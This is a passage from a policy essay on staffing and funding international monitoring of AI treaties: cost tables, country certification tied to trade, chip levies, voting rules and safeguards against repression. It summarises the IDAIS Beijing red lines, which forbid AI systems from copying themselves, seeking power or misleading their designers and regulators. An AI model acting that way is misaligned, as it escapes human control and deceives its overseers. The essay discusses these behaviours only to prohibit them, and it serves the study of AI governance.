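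Bans on using AI in certain ways require more domestic monitoring. Foreign monitors can't read every police contract to see whether a city has bought a forbidden surveillance system, and they rarely speak the local language. But the government may itself be the violator, so national monitoring alone is not enough. National courts and auditors could do the routine work while an international body accepted complaints from citizens and journalists.

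### What each arrangement might cost

If 150 states each employed ten people at $60,000 a year, their pay would total $90 million. Six regional centres, each with 60 specialists at $100,000, would cost $36 million. All the figures in the table are assumptions, including the 200 international inspectors at $150,000.

| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | National offices | Regional centres | International inspectorate |
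|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of specialists | 90 | 36 | 30 |
| Two officials in each state | included | 18 | 18 |
| Equipment | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Travel | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 126 | 75 | 68 |

The equipment budget is $200,000 for each national office, $2 million for each regional centre and $10 million for the inspectorate. Travel costs $40,000 per national office, $25,000 per regional specialist and $50,000 per international inspector. The inspectorate looks cheap partly because chip makers and intelligence services would pay for much of the information it uses.

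Small changes in the assumptions change the ranking. Cutting one person from every national office saves $9 million in total, so offices of four people would cost $72 million, slightly less than the regional centres. A country with a single 20-megawatt site would need a team of about four or five. If national officials earned $20,000 instead of $60,000, the totals would be $66 million for national offices, $63 million for regional centres and $56 million for the inspectorate. But low pay might drive away the staff who know most about AI.

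The choice between regional centres and national offices also depends on the workload. At 220 working days a year, the regional specialists could give each country about 530 person-days, and its own two officials would add 440. The combined 970 or so would easily cover one 20-megawatt site, which might take 366 person-days in the first year. If better algorithms made much smaller clusters dangerous, each country might need 1,500 person-days. The centres would then have to double in size, raising the total cost to $132 million, while national offices of ten could do the work with their existing staff.

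A mixed arrangement avoids paying for ten people in each country with little to inspect. Thirty states with large data centres could have full offices, while the other 120 could have two officials each and share three regional centres. On the same assumptions, this would cost about $68 million.

Testing frontier models would change the budget far more than any of these choices. Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about $65 million in 2025, nearly as much as the whole mixed arrangement would cost. If all 150 states copied it, they would spend almost $10 billion a year. This is another reason to leave the dangerous tests to a few institutes.

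### Deadlines and payments

A treaty can give weaker states more time without leaving a gap in the ban, which would apply from the first day. A state could name a contact within a month and register its large clusters within 120 days, as in the MIRI draft. It could then have two or three years to staff an office, if it let a visiting team do the office's work in the meantime.

If promised help arrives late, the office's deadline should move by the same amount. Otherwise donors could punish the state for a failure they caused.

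Payment for results is harder to design for enforcement than for ordinary aid. A bonus for each violation found would encourage false accusations, and a bonus for a clean record would encourage officials not to look. Paying for work that outsiders can test would be better. For example, the treaty body could ask a chip maker to leave one real shipment out of the sales records it shares, then see whether the national authority found that shipment through customs. A state that passed would receive its next instalment, and one that failed would get more training before another test.

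### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues want to link good enforcement to trade. Their organisation would certify countries, not companies, in four steps.

1. Members agree on minimum standards. The report's examples include licences for training runs above 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
2. The organisation checks whether a country has adopted the standards in law and can enforce them.
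3. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell those countries chips and models.
4. To keep its own certificate, a country has to put these trade restrictions into its law.

The last step is meant to make enforcement the default. Governments often avoid punishing a treaty violator because each would rather leave the burden to others. Under this plan, they would have to change their laws and risk losing their own certificates to avoid imposing the punishment. However, the threat depends on a few large markets, and if one left, others might follow.

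Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start the regime and use trade to draw in the rest. The plan excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so it could not enforce a red line against a secret state project.

A country such as Tanzania sells hardly any AI products, so refusing to import them would put little pressure on it, but refusing to export AI to it could hurt it badly, because its clinics and schools use foreign systems. The poorest states could lose access to AI because they lack inspectors, even though they host few chips. A provisional certificate would avoid this by letting a state keep trading while a regional centre or the inspectorate monitored its companies, as long as its own authorities acted on the findings.

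Certification could also have grades. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, rates countries on 11 outcomes and puts those that do poorly on a "grey" or "black" list. Countries on an AI grey list could receive help and extra inspections first, and face a trade ban only if their governments refused to cooperate.

### The Beijing statement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, reached a similar idea from the side of red lines. In March 2024 participants in Beijing agreed on IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It would forbid AI systems to:

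- copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase their own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could cross any of these lines.

The scientists wanted governments to start registering large models and training runs immediately. Countries would then have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard.

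The Beijing statement refers only to auditing a country's regulations, whereas Trager and colleagues would also audit its ability to enforce them. This difference matters for lower-capacity states because a government could pass the Beijing audit by copying a good law and not enforcing it. Many parties to the chemical weapons treaty took decades even to pass the laws it requires.

The scientists also named no auditor, though IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* suggests that an international body could use verification methods to check how states apply the rules at home. The scientists offered no help to countries that failed, but a condition on market access is fair to a poor country only if somebody helps the country meet it.

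### Gifts, fixed contributions or a levy

Voluntary donations are the quickest source of support, because a donor can send trainers or equipment without waiting for a treaty. They suit one-off purchases such as a customs database, but they are a poor way to fund inspectors' salaries, which still have to be paid after a donor loses interest.

Fixed contributions are steadier. If states used the scale for the UN's regular budget, the United States would pay at most 22% of the $75 million regional arrangement, or $16.5 million, and the poorest countries would each pay 0.001%, or $750. China pays about 20% under that scale, so it and the United States would together supply roughly two-fifths of the money. The MIRI draft would have these two countries pay the whole regular budget, which would spare poor countries the expense but give the United States and China even more control.

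A levy would make the industry that creates the need for oversight pay for it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) examines this idea for national taxes, mainly in the United States. They argue that regulators need a steadier income than yearly budgets provide, and note that American tobacco companies already help pay for their own regulation through fees. For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, up to $10 million.

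The rate could be low. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A yearly charge of $4 on each would raise $88 million, enough to fund the regional arrangement. An H100 costs about $30,000, so the yearly charge would be about 0.01% of its price.

Choosing what to charge for is harder. A charge on computing work would require meters that don't yet exist. A yearly charge on registered chips would give owners a reason not to register, which would damage the register. A single charge when the manufacturer sells the chip is better, because there are few sellers and they already have the records. At $4 a year over a five-year working life, the charge would be $20 per chip.

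Faivre and Cen also list objections to AI taxes. Companies may move to countries without the tax, lobby for exemptions or treat payment as permission to carry on. Relocation matters less if the charge falls on sales by a few manufacturers. Treating payment as permission is a serious problem for a ban, so the levy should apply only to legal sales and never replace a penalty. Governments would also have to reserve the revenue for oversight, or finance ministries could spend it on something else.

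A levy on chip sales creates one further conflict of interest, because the inspectorate would lose money if a treaty succeeded in slowing those sales. It could depend less on new sales by building a reserve in years when sales are high. A sensible combination would use the levy for permanent staff, fixed contributions to cover any shortfall, and gifts for equipment.

### Would the great powers control it?

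The MIRI draft would give smaller parties no vote, and few governments would welcome foreign inspectors on those terms. An African state could reasonably fear that the United States would use inspections to drive out Chinese data centres, or that China would use them to drive out American ones.

Scher and colleagues reply that voting power has to reflect who controls AI development and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They would admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but that would still leave out the states with the least capacity.

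Voting rules could vary by decision. Trager and colleagues describe several ways to keep powerful states interested, including weighted votes and reserved seats. The IAEA, for example, reserves board seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. Great powers' votes could count for more when the organisation sets technical thresholds, which need fast expert decisions. A finding that a country had violated the treaty could require two majorities, one among AI producers and one among all other members. Donors and recipients could share control of the assistance budget equally, as they do in the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund.

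The great powers would keep their influence under these rules because they would still control the chips. But small states are already subject to that influence. The United States imposed its November licensing rule without giving the affected countries a vote or an appeal. A treaty with published standards and a right to challenge findings could protect small states more than they are protected now, though only if the great powers respected it.

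### Could monitoring tools serve repression?

A chip register is fairly harmless, but enforcement can also involve collecting customers' names, researchers' contacts and records of what people do with computers. A government with the power to enter server rooms without notice could use it against a newspaper. Training its officials to analyse logs might help them identify the paper's sources.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers and training runs. They argue that the current course is more dangerous, because superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people control over the most powerful technology ever made. Even if they are right about the world as a whole, police in a country that receives new equipment could still use it against dissidents, so this domestic risk needs separate safeguards.

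Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to very large amounts of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the same devices. This would protect most people, since a newspaper or human-rights group has no use for thousands of AI chips. The protection would be weaker under the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s, which would cover some universities, because inspectors have to see more private activity when the threshold is lower.

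Donors can build other limits into their help:

- pay for chip inventories and electricity records, but not for phone interception, facial recognition or lie detectors;
- require companies to name only customers who use more than a set amount of computing;
- make officials obtain a judge's approval to examine content, except in an emergency, and keep a record of every search for outside auditors;
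- suspend the help if the government uses it against journalists or opponents.

In a country without independent judges, some of these limits would not be enforced in practice. The safest form of help for such a country is a visiting team that counts chips, takes its equipment home and shares only what the national authority needs to act. Suspending help would then not necessarily end the inspections, because the treaty could still require the government to admit the inspectors.

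### Donors who leave and states that join for the money

Chatham House, a London think tank, points to the American withdrawal from the World Health Organization and climate agreements, and to cuts in American aid and the UN's own spending. A monitoring system that depended on one donor government could collapse after an election. The loss would be worst where foreign staff had done all the work and took the records with them when they left.

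Limiting each donor to a quarter of the budget would help prevent any single departure from closing the system. Recipients should also own the database and keep copies of every record. An endowment would offer the most security. At a 4% return, $1.9 billion would fund the $75 million-a-year arrangement indefinitely, and Guterres proposed a range for the UN's AI fund that includes this amount. But raising so much before a treaty exists seems unlikely.

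The sums are too small for the main danger to be that governments sign to collect the money and then do nothing. The regional arrangement costs an average of $500,000 per country, much of it provided as visiting specialists rather than as cash that a minister could steal. Paying in instalments and testing whether the work is really being done would limit the remaining losses. A government that joined for the money would still be useful if it kept its chip register accurate.

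Small sums of money have little effect on countries with large data-centre industries. Half a million dollars would not persuade Malaysia, which has billions in data-centre investment, to turn away a large customer, though continued access to chips might. Assistance can therefore teach a data-centre hub how to comply, but the incentive has to come from trade.

### What Washington and Beijing would accept in late 2026

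The United States and China have begun to talk about dangerous AI, but neither has accepted anything close to international inspection. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first need technical staff to run the channel and a domestic system that required companies to report such cases. The channel would not automatically warn a third country if an agent broke into one of its ministries.

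Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but Bessent described only the military commitment. The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

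Xi's words do not amount to consent to inspections. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. It also sees no incentive for the United States to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former American security official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

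A treaty that inspected only countries other than the two powers would avoid these objections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, since its safeguards are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. But this would exempt the countries with about 90% of the computing power in known AI clusters, and smaller states would have good reason to refuse to join. The two powers would at least have to let each other's specialists, or a third party they both trust, check their largest sites.

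Regional centres do not need to wait for that. To keep receiving American chips, data-centre operators in Southeast Asia already have to find out whether their customers are based in China. Malaysia and its neighbours could agree on one form for recording customers, share a few auditors and ask customers from every country the same questions. The United States might pay for some of this to support its export controls, even while it rejects global rules. But American money would make Chinese customers suspicious, so the centre should have other donors and tell the American and Chinese governments what it does with the records.
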